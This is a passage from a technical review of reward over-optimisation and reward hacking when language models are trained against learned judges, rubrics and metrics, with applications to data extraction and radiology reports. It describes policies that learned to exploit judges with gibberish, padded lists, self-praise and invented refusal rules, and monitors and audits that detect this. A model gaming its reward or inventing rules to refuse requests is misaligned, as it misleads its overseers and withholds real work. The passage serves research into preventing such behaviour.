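Coste and colleagues used a set-up like Gao and colleagues', with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and policies that followed general instructions. Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, the two pessimistic scores showed no over-optimisation, even when the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels, but the mean over-optimised with those noisy labels. All three ended with a higher gold reward than the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones.

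In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic scores alone reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

The ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned five pretrained models five times each, giving 25 reward models for each of three tasks, two on summarisation and one on dialogue. The reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged as a policy was trained against one of them. Scores differed most between models from different pretraining runs, and ensembles of those models worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

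Even the better ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and all the reward models scored them highly. An extraction model that leaves difficult fields blank makes a similar error. Reward models trained on labels that miss omissions would probably all miss them too, so their agreement would not reveal the problem.

Eisenstein and colleagues also point out a problem with using the lowest score. As an earlier section explained, training on comparisons leaves an unknown constant in all of a reward model's scores for a document. If one model's constant is very low, that model will always give the lowest score, and the other four will have no effect. To prevent this, the researchers add a term to the training loss that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

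*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that running five large reward models takes more memory and computation than running one. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less of both, such as one shared model with several scoring heads. But models that share most of their parameters also share their pretraining, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes.

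### Planning for the worst reward

A single proxy can also support a pessimistic score. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy and train the policy for the worst of them. Using the same units as before, the worst case is

r · proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

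In the earlier example with r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, this guarantees a true gain of 0.38 when χ² is 1.5, slightly more than Laidlaw and colleagues' 0.33.

The formula also applies to the example in which the judge's score did not reflect a serious error. With r = 0.90, χ² = 24 and no change in the judge's score, the worst case is a loss of about 2.2 standard deviations of the true reward, which matches the actual loss in that example. Training on this objective would discourage the change that introduced the error, even though the judge's score did not fall. It would equally discourage any other change of that size that did not raise the judge's score, including useful ones.

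Liu and colleagues tested their method on four simulated control tasks and a chatbot. It got better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and similar true rewards. On the chatbot task, an ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the base policy. The ensemble also had a lower worst-case score than Liu and colleagues' method, though their method maximises that score.

The main difficulty is choosing r. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.4 for the chatbot. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. An extraction developer could estimate r from a sample of outputs with known downstream impact, but if serious errors are rare, a few more or fewer in the sample could change the estimate considerably.

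### Collecting new labels during training

Developers can also stop periodically, label the policy's current outputs and train a new proxy. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that splitting a total distance d into k rounds increases the gold reward by β · d · log k, assuming α and β stay the same and distances add up across rounds. In the reinforcement learning example, two rounds would raise the gain at d = 5.29 from 1.59 to 2.69.

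They did not test this, and the formula must break down for very short rounds. The estimate also assumes that each new proxy is as good as the first, which requires enough new labels in each round. New labels also help when training an extraction model because they can cover damaging errors that the policy did not make when training began.

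## How models exploit judges during training

To find out what the policy has learned to do, researchers have to look at which wrong outputs the judge accepts and how the policy comes to produce more of them. Measuring when the gold reward starts to fall doesn't show this. Most of the experiments below used mathematics problems or open-ended questions, so any conclusions about extraction are inferences.

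### Rules that reject and judges that accept

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) compared rule-based checkers with learned judges on mathematics problems that had reference answers. Three widely used checkers accepted hardly any wrong answers but rejected about 14% of the right ones, often because of an unexpected format. They made this mistake more often on answers from stronger models.

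The researchers then built a hybrid, in which a rule checks every answer and a small language model rechecks only those the rule rejects. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 57.3 across six benchmarks after training with the hybrid and 55.0 after training with the rule alone. Training with the hybrid took about a quarter longer. An extraction developer could similarly use exact match first and send only mismatches, such as "Qandahar", to a judge.

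Next, the team fine-tuned the judge. On answers that the rule had rejected, its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. But about 450 steps into training with the fine-tuned judge, the training reward jumped while the gold reward, a score from GPT-4o, fell. The policy had learned to submit single symbols or long runs of gibberish instead of answers. Even the policy's best checkpoint averaged only 55.6. Training with the untuned judge did not cause this problem, so a developer who chose between the two judges by test accuracy would have chosen the worse one for training.

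A third kind of judge, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, held up well. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of the gold reward throughout training. Huang and colleagues suspect that a policy can steer a judge's written reasoning.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review of 58 studies that the kind of error a judge makes matters more than how often it makes errors. Let a be the false accept rate and b the false reject rate. If the errors are random, a wrong output earns a on average and a right one earns 1 − b. The difference is

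J = 1 − a − b

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so learning depends on this difference, J. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, J is 0.7, and the policy still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. It learns nothing when J is 0, and it learns to produce wrong outputs when J is negative.

Policies can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. The review describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives J = 0.2. A Qwen model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. However, a Llama model collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were flipped, so the tolerance varies.

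An error that the policy can learn to trigger is much more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues altered a correct rule so that it also accepted any answer containing one particular word. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the unaltered rule. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

Some errors are systematic, but the policy cannot exploit them. In one study, for example, faulty software tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. The table gives an invented extraction example of each kind of error.

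| Kind of error | Example in extraction | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | the verdict on a spelling variant changes from run to run | slower learning, sometimes lower final accuracy |
| Exploitable false accept | the judge accepts any event count that comes with a quotation from the report | a plateau or a collapse |
| Systematic, but not exploitable | the reference answers for one hospital's reports are wrong | little change or a gradual loss |

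Two judges with the same false accept rate can therefore have very different effects. But the evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

Huang and colleagues' untuned judge accepted many nonsense answers in tests, yet their policy never exploited it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. If the policy writes N outputs per training step, the expected number of rewarded outputs with a given pattern is

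exposure = N × (share of outputs with the pattern) × (false accept rate for the pattern)

Suppose a policy writes 256 outputs per step and pads a list of side effects in 4% of them. If the judge accepts 30% of padded lists, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.3 = 3.1 accepted errors per step. If the policy also invents a trial arm in 0.5% of outputs and the judge accepts 90% of those, that exposure is 1.2. The policy would probably exploit padding first, even though a test of the judge alone would make invented arms look like the bigger problem.

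To test the formula, Lyu and colleagues used 14 patterns of worthless answer to mathematics problems, including stray symbols, gibberish and bare claims to be correct. Their policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote these by itself only 19 times in 174,760 outputs. So they taught it the patterns by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the policy so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how readily the judges accepted it. They recorded every exposure score before training began.

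They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges, and the policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false accept rate in only 6 and the highest frequency in only 2. In six further runs, they planted just two patterns, one with higher exposure and the other with either a higher false accept rate or a higher frequency. The policy exploited the pattern with higher exposure first in all six.

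All the exploitation happened on hard problems. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of the outputs, each accepted output has an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). This advantage is 1.87 when q is 20%, about the acceptance rate on hard problems, and 0.70 when q is 64%, about the rate on easy ones. On a hard problem, a worthless answer that the judge accepts may be the only one in its group that receives any reward.

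For training to reinforce a pattern, the judge must also accept it more often than the group's other outputs. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of extractions that swap the two trial arms. Training would then discourage the swap on an easy report where the judge accepts 80% of all outputs, but encourage it on a difficult report where the judge accepts only 20%. Extraction models already make such errors without anyone planting them, so the errors could be common from the first training step.

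Developers can use exposure to audit a judge before training. They would sample outputs from the starting policy (Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 for each version and difficulty level), measure how often each type of error occurs and how often the judge accepts it, and first fix the flaw with the highest product of these two rates. The audit covers only the error types that developers list, and it predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a second pattern later replaced the first. The experiments involved only one small policy and mostly planted patterns.

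Fixing one flaw in a judge may not delay exploitation for long. When the researchers blocked the first pattern that a policy had exploited, it moved to another only 10 or 20 steps later than before. Gupta and Joshi report more success from retraining judges on inputs that had fooled them. False accepts during training fell from an average of 655 to 42, and none of the previous collapses recurred. Still, a new search found inputs that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

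### Flaws that accompany good answers

A policy may find a judge's flaw sooner if the flaw rewards behaviour that already goes along with good work. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by giving a rubric judge known biases. The reward was an ordinary judge's score, plus 0.5 whenever the output had a chosen feature. They tried four features on each of two tasks, instruction following and health questions, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the policy. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs.

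For the first 60 steps of each run, the team calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful output has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A value below 1 means the feature is less common in successful outputs.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
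| Health questions | particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instruction following | particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | a particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health questions | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, exploitation began later when the odds ratio was lower, probably because a policy that learns to give better answers also produces more of whatever accompanies them. Six runs with one small model can't establish this firmly. If it holds for extraction, a judge that gives higher scores to outputs with supporting quotations would be at risk of exploitation early in training, because careful extractions tend to include them. The policy could then learn to attach a quotation to a wrong number.

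### Weak and strong rubric judges

A judge that marks many separate criteria lets researchers see where a policy gains its reward. In the Scale AI study *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met.

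For each subject, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies also graded the outputs, but its grades never contributed to the reward. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, measured against the panel's majority. The strong judge wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%.

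Every 25 steps, the team looked at which criteria the judge had started to credit since the previous check, and calculated

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

The sums run over all criteria on all the test questions, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and J (unrelated to the J above) is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the judge has started to credit three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects only the first, the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%.

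With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of what the policy had newly learned to get credit for was wrong, according to the panel. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate also rose under the weak judge for medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

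The judge's random errors could explain part of the increase, because they make up a larger share of new credits once real progress slows and fewer new credits are deserved. But the policy trained with the weak judge also got worse. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end.

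GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of the 53,447 wrong credits, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into three types. The last column of the table is an inference about extraction, not an experimental result.

| Type of failure | Share | What the judge does | Possible equivalent in extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial match | 36.0% | accepts an answer that meets only part of a criterion | passes "both event counts are correct" when only one is |
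| Implicit content | 34.6% | credits something that the answer never states | treats a blank event count as zero |
| Imprecise match | 29.4% | accepts a related but different claim | accepts the number who stopped treatment as the number with heart failure |

The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting a criterion into single fields should prevent many partial matches in extraction. It would not help the judge catch a plausible number taken from the wrong row of a table, which is the mistake most likely to distort a meta-analysis.

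### Knowing when to stop

The held-out panel showed that the weak judge's reward had stopped tracking quality, so developers could use such a panel to decide when to stop training. But a panel is expensive to run at every check, and its judges may make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the verdicts of nine frontier judges carried only about as much information as two independent votes.

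Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a stopping signal that needs no other model, which they call the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the rubric, sample ten answers to each question, and measure how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average of [ℓ(answer | question) − ℓ(answer | question and rubric)]

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If it is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap close to zero means that the policy already writes as if it had seen the rubric.

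In all four main runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak judge, the training reward peaked at the end of the run, so it could not be used to find the panel's peak. In extraction, however, the gap would not reveal some errors, because it compares the policy only with itself. If a policy misreads a table both with and without the rubric, the gap can be near zero even though the count is wrong.

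### Changing the criteria during training

A policy can exploit a rubric more easily if the same criteria earn reward at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore leave out a random selection of criteria at each step. The reward is

R = Σ m·w·s / Σ m·w

where s is 1 if the judge marks a criterion as met, w is its weight, and m is 1 if the criterion counts at this step. All outputs in a group face the same selection, which keeps their scores comparable.

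The team tested this on medical and science questions with Qwen models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, supplied the gold score. Dropping 30% or 50% of the criteria raised the late-training gold score by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science.

The method mostly slowed the decline. For the 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, the gold score late in training averaged 50.4 without dropout and 57.4 with half the criteria dropped. The run without dropout had earlier peaked at 67.5, so a developer who could recognise that peak and stop training there would have had a much better model than dropout produced late in training.

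Dropout could also weaken the criteria that matter most. If a rubric gives the event counts a weight of 5 and three minor fields a weight of 1 each, an output with wrong counts but correct minor fields scores 3/8. When dropout removes the criterion for the counts, the same output scores 3/3. A developer could exempt that criterion from dropout, but the policy would then have a fixed target again.

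### What the rubric leaves out

A better judge doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model. The panel members preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

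About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% rewarded it for being accurate or leaving something out. As training went on, the answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This matches what the weights rewarded, but the evidence that the weights caused it is correlational, and judges without a rubric have biases too.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) found the same behaviour in a task much closer to extraction. An access-control program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, and a 4-billion-parameter model has to name the features that decided the outcome. Software can determine those features exactly, so the researchers could compare each faulty reward with the true one.

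| Reward used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| (before training) | 0.73 |
| Exact reward, with precision and recall | 0.87 |
| Recall only | 0.69 |
| Whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.64 to 0.67 |
| Exact reward, with each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.65 to 0.68 |
| Language model reading the answers | 0.87 |

With the recall-only reward, the average number of features the model named rose from 6.1 to 7.4. The reward reached 0.97 because it did not penalize naming extra features. In extraction, a fixed schema limits this for fields that take a single value, such as an event count, but the model can still add extra items to a list of side effects.

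Random misreading also did real damage here, although the review found that random errors mostly slow learning. The noise level was high, since a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features affects about 80% of outputs (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

Arunkumar and colleagues tried to predict these results before training by measuring how often each reward preferred the worse of two answers and whether it tended to score too high or too low. Both measurements mattered. For the same amount of ranking error reaching the policy, rewards that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. Rewards that scored too high also did more damage on a second software implementation, but the size of the difference was uncertain. The language-model judge ranked answers well and scored slightly low, and it did no measurable harm in its single run. An extraction developer could get both measurements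 from the matched pairs of errors described in an earlier section.

### Penalties written during training

Nobody can list every undesirable behaviour in advance, but a developer can add penalties as new ones appear. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automate this. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs with their reward scores and looks for habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can then write a new penalty, which a smaller judge applies to all later outputs:

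reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

The method drops a penalty when no sampled output triggers it any longer.

The tests covered clinical counselling and creative writing, and used a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and reward models trained on human preferences. An outside benchmark for each task measured quality.

| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Score at the end |
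|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing | with evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Unlike rubric dropout, the penalties clearly raised the best score as well as slowing the decline. The habits were easy to see in a batch of outputs. Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with the same word, and nearly all the stories were about the same theme. A batch of outputs would also reveal an extraction model that left every difficult field blank, but not one that sometimes read 12 as 13, because finding that error requires checking the number against the trial report.

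### Judges that reason

Letting a judge reason before scoring can change how a model exploits it without preventing the exploitation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen judges to imitate its scores on general instructions. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before giving a score, and others scored immediately.

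The policies hacked every non-reasoning judge, at sizes from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges only delayed the hacking, and neither a KL penalty nor rubrics from the gold judge prevented it. The gold scores of policies trained with reasoning judges kept rising. Test accuracy had not predicted this difference, since the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge (0.88 against 0.86).

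The researchers then inspected 100 outputs from a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In all of them, the policy refused the request, invented a rule that forbade it, and added a favourable review of its own refusal. The gold judge gave such outputs high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. The policy also beat the baseline model 89.6% of the time on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

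The small reasoning judges were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning and presumably picked up its blind spots. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's reasoning, policies hacked them in the usual way, and the policies' scores from the gold judge fell. A high score from a second judge is therefore poor evidence of quality if the training judge learned from that second judge.

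These results seem to conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, whose most robust judge wrote out no reasoning. But that judge compared short answers with a reference, while the judges here had to assess open-ended text without one. Extraction is closer to Huang and colleagues' task when a verified reference exists. Developers can also show the judge only the field values, which leaves little room for persuasive text. Free-text fields, such as notes or quoted evidence, would still need checking.

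### Errors that only an audit can find

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for signs of hacking. The agent receives the prompts, outputs, scores and rubrics, but no information about the hidden bonus. By comparing early outputs with late ones, the best version found all six exploits and dated them to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed three of the six.

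Those exploits were visible in the text. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that training records are not enough, in general, to detect errors the judge accepts. Suppose a judge gives identical verdicts in two cases, but every output it accepts is right in the first case and some are wrong in the second. Training proceeds the same way and leaves the same record in both, so no method that uses only the record can tell them apart. An agent that reads logs can do better only by adding outside knowledge, such as that self-praise is not a sign of quality. It would need the trial report to recognise that an extracted 13 should be 12.

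The remedy Moya and colleagues propose is to audit some of the accepted outputs for correctness. Let p be the probability that the judge accepts an output. If the judge never rejects a right output, then

p = p(right) + p(accepted error)

The correction makes audited errors less likely and removes any part of the adjustment that would change how fast p is growing. As a result, the probability that these errors lose goes, to a first approximation, to correct outputs.

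They tested this on simple simulated decision problems and on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the reward checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. With ordinary GRPO, the reward accepted 99.4% of outputs on test prompts, but 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted output during training raised the share of correct outputs to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

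This is a large effect, but it comes from a toy task where a program supplied the audits and the reward never rejected a right answer. For extraction, a person would have to compare outputs with the documents. If each training step produces 256 outputs and half are accepted, auditing a quarter of the accepted ones means 32 checks per step. At the 13 minutes per study that Sercombe and colleagues measured, those checks would take about seven hours. It would take less work to have people verify the values in a sample of documents once, since a program could then audit every output for those documents.

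## Whether training on a judge reduces costly errors

A policy that never learns to exploit its judge may still make the errors that matter downstream as often as it did before training. For example, a judge may correctly give a low score whenever the policy reads 12 treatment events as 13. A test with planted errors can show that the judge detects this mistake, but not whether the trained policy makes it less often in trial reports that the judge never scored.

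Testing whether training on a judge reduces costly errors requires a different evaluator to count those errors before and after training, separately from harmless ones. The closest evidence comes from models that write radiology reports, which several teams have trained on measures of clinical quality, and from models that answer factual questions.

Judges with similar overall accuracy can also reward different behavior in a policy. Lu and colleagues compared CRIMSON, the severity-weighted metric, with their small judge after reinforcement learning. Averaged over serious errors and harmless changes, the two had similar accuracy (77.8% and 78.5%). But the small judge caught only 66.5% of the serious errors, 8.5 points fewer than CRIMSON, and passed 90.5% of the harmless changes, 10 points more. CRIMSON was especially better at catching wrong sizes and distances, so a policy trained on the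 small judge would be penalized less often for wrong measurements.

### Four rewards for the same report writer

Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, took a model with 8 billion parameters that describes chest X-rays and trained it with GRPO four times, using a different reward each time. All four rewards compare the model's report with a radiologist's. One is the embedding-based BERTScore, and the other three work as follows:

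- GLEU counts shared sequences of words.
- RadGraph-F1 uses a model to pick out the findings, the body parts and the relations between them in each report, and computes F1 on those.
- RadCliQ is a weighted sum of RadGraph-F1, BERTScore, BLEU and a comparison based on CheXbert, a classifier that detects 14 conditions in a report. Its designers combined these to agree better with radiologists than any one of them does.

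| Reward in training | RadCliQ (lower is better) | RadGraph-F1 | BERTScore | GREEN | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 19.0 | 53.3 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 0.86 | 25.8 | 59.2 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 0.93 | 23.9 | 61.6 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 0.92 | 25.3 | 59.2 | 33.7 | 209 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 1.20 | 20.1 | 48.8 | 23.5 | 93 |

Training on RadCliQ gave the best result on four of the study's seven measures. This is less impressive than it sounds because three of the four were RadCliQ itself, RadGraph-F1 (a component of RadCliQ) and agreement on CheXbert's labels (which is close to another component). The fourth was ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording.

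Training on RadGraph-F1 improved only RadGraph-F1 and cut the reports to less than half their length, which Gundersen and colleagues call a strong sign of reward hacking. It also raised RadGraph-F1 less than the other three rewards did, perhaps because the reward and the evaluation used different versions of the metric. *REVA-PO* (2026) likewise found that a RadGraph-F1 reward improved RadGraph-F1 but left other metrics lower than training on BLEU-4 did. In one of its examples, a jumble of medical keywords scores higher than a coherent report. In both studies, a metric built around clinical content did worse as a reward than simple word overlap.

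GREEN is the measure closest to a count of costly errors, and none of the four runs trained on it. Its score is

matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

GREEN scores were highest after training on GLEU, a metric with no medical content. But a GREEN score can rise even if the report contains the same errors. For example, a report with 3 matched findings and 1 significant error scores 0.75, and adding 3 more correct findings raises the score to 0.86. Gundersen and colleagues suggest that longer reports may explain part of the advantage of GLEU and BERTScore over RadCliQ.

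All of these outcomes are metrics, and no radiologist read the reports. RadCliQ's agreement with radiologists' judgment is also uncertain. When Baharoon and colleagues compared metrics with radiologists' counts of significant errors, Kendall's tau was only 0.12 to 0.35 for RadCliQ, but 0.46 to 0.58 for BERTScore, one of RadCliQ's components. The training experiment is good evidence that the choice of reward matters a great deal, but it doesn't show which reward led to the fewest dangerous reports.

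### Weighting conditions by severity

*RadHiera* (Du, Yang and Li, 2025) puts severity into the reward directly. A classifier lists the conditions in the summary section of the generated report and of the reference, and the reward is

r = Σ w · (TP − FN − FP)

The sum runs over conditions, and w is larger for critical ones such as pneumothorax. TP is 1 if both summaries contain the condition, FN is 1 if the model missed it, and FP is 1 if the model invented it. Suppose the reference has a pneumothorax, with a hypothetical weight of 3, and a partly collapsed area of lung, with a weight of 1. A summary that misses only the minor condition scores 3 − 1 = 2, and one that misses only the pneumothorax scores 1 − 3 = −2. With equal weights, both would score 0.

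However, these weights don't make the policy more cautious about critical conditions. If the policy gives a condition probability p, reporting it scores w(2p − 1) on average and leaving it out scores −wp. Reporting therefore scores higher whenever p is above 1/3, regardless of w. A larger weight makes the condition count for more when GRPO compares the outputs in a group, which strengthens the training signal for recognising it. To make the policy report doubtful cases of pneumothorax more readily, a miss would have to be penalised more than a false alarm. If the penalty were three times as large, the threshold would drop to 1/5.

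Du and colleagues tested parts of their reward by removing them. The base reward covers language and medical facts, and the consistency reward checks that every condition in the summary also appears in the detailed findings.

| Rewards in training | F1 on conditions | Summaries consistent with findings |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 0.332 | 0.747 |
| Base | 0.368 | 0.772 |
| Base and consistency | 0.368 | 0.789 |
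| Base and severity | 0.359 | 0.821 |
| All three | 0.394 | 0.851 |

Adding the severity reward to the other two raised F1 from 0.368 to 0.394, but adding it to the base reward alone lowered F1 slightly, so its benefit is uncertain. F1 also treats all conditions alike, so the gain could have come from mild ones. And because no version of the reward weighted all conditions equally, the improvement might come from rewarding correct conditions in the summary, whatever their severity.

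A related design gives more weight to rare conditions. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares a model trained this way, ARIVE, with the same model trained without the weights. On 142 test cases, micro F1, which pools all conditions so that common ones dominate, was 0.505 for both versions. Macro F1, which averages the 14 conditions equally, was 0.444 with the weights and 0.400 without. This suggests that weighting helped with rare conditions. On the full test set, though, the gap in macro F1 was much smaller, at 0.408 against 0.400. Rarity is also a poor measure of how much an error matters downstream. In a set of trial reports, weighting by rarity would favour whichever fields are seldom filled in, even if no analysis uses them.

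### Studies in which radiologists read the reports

The ARIVE team also had a radiologist grade 100 cases without knowing which model wrote each report. ARIVE beat a much larger general model, Qwen3.5, on every clinical metric, but the radiologist gave them nearly the same average grade, 3.47 and 3.51 out of 5. Qwen3.5's reports mentioned 216 observations absent from the reference reports, compared with 66 for ARIVE. Huang and colleagues suggest that the radiologist, who could see the X-ray, accepted some of these. The reference reports themselves averaged only 3.88, so a reward based on them would penalise some correct findings.

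Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*. They trained UniRG-CXR, a model that generates imaging reports, with a reward that combined ordinary metrics with CheXprompt, a language-model judge that counts clinical errors. On 1,024 validation cases, errors per report fell steadily during training with the full reward, but fluctuated with no clear improvement when the reward left out CheXprompt. Because CheXprompt also counted the errors in both runs, this mainly shows that training on a judge improves that judge's score.

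Four radiologists compared reports from UniRG-CXR, which was trained partly on a judge, CheXprompt, with reports from GPT-5 and two medical models, MedGemma and MedVersa. They found substantially fewer clinically significant false findings and omissions in UniRG-CXR's reports. However, the other models differ from UniRG-CXR in much more than the reward, including their training data. Grading the version trained without CheXprompt would have isolated the judge's contribution, but the radiologists didn't do this.

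*CARE-X* (Ranjit, Porya and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap. The team trained a report writer on BERTScore, RadGraph and GREEN, and sensibly kept CRIMSON aside for testing. But they scored the model with it only after reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how much that training changed the CRIMSON score.

None of these teams ran the better-controlled experiment of training the same model twice, once with severity weights and once with equal weights, and having clinicians count serious and harmless errors in both sets of reports.

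### The same outputs under different checkers

Even when training helps, the size of the improvement can depend on who measures it. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task much like extraction with a fixed schema. A model fills in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray. A second model, the checker, is given the checklist and one sentence from a report, but not the X-ray, and decides whether the checklist supports the sentence. The reward is 1 when the checker's verdict agrees with a label taken from the original report.

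The team measured success by the share of correct sentences accepted plus the share of wrong sentences rejected, minus 1. A checker that ignores the X-ray would score 0%, and a perfect one would score 100%. On 273 pairs of X-rays from new patients, training raised this score by 12.6 points when measured with a fixed rule, 11.8 with a medical model not used in training, and only 6.6 with the checker used in training. The checklists clearly improved, but from a very low start of 2 to 4 points.

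The checklists often omitted findings, and the checkers handled these omissions differently. When a checklist didn't mention pleural effusion, one model accepted correct statements such as "no pleural effusion" 1% of the time and another accepted them 97% of the time. During training, a program had filled these gaps with "absent" and put the findings in a fixed order. Applying the same two steps in a test on 237 pairs raised the gain measured by the training checker from 3.8 to 6.0 points and lowered the gain measured by the medical model from 7.0 to 3.1. Neither change was clear on its own, but the difference between the two changes was clear and appeared again in new patients.

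An extraction judge would face the same problem with a blank event count, which could mean that no events occurred, that the report doesn't give the number, or that the model didn't find it. Developers can avoid some of this ambiguity by using a schema that records these cases differently.

### Which verdicts carry over to new questions

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested much more directly what a policy learns from its judge and applies to new cases. In 814 training runs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" scored 0.5, so guessing raised the expected score only when the model was more likely right than wrong. Each run used 750 questions for training and about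 750 others for testing. The graders included an answer key, five small open judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders whose mistakes the researchers chose.

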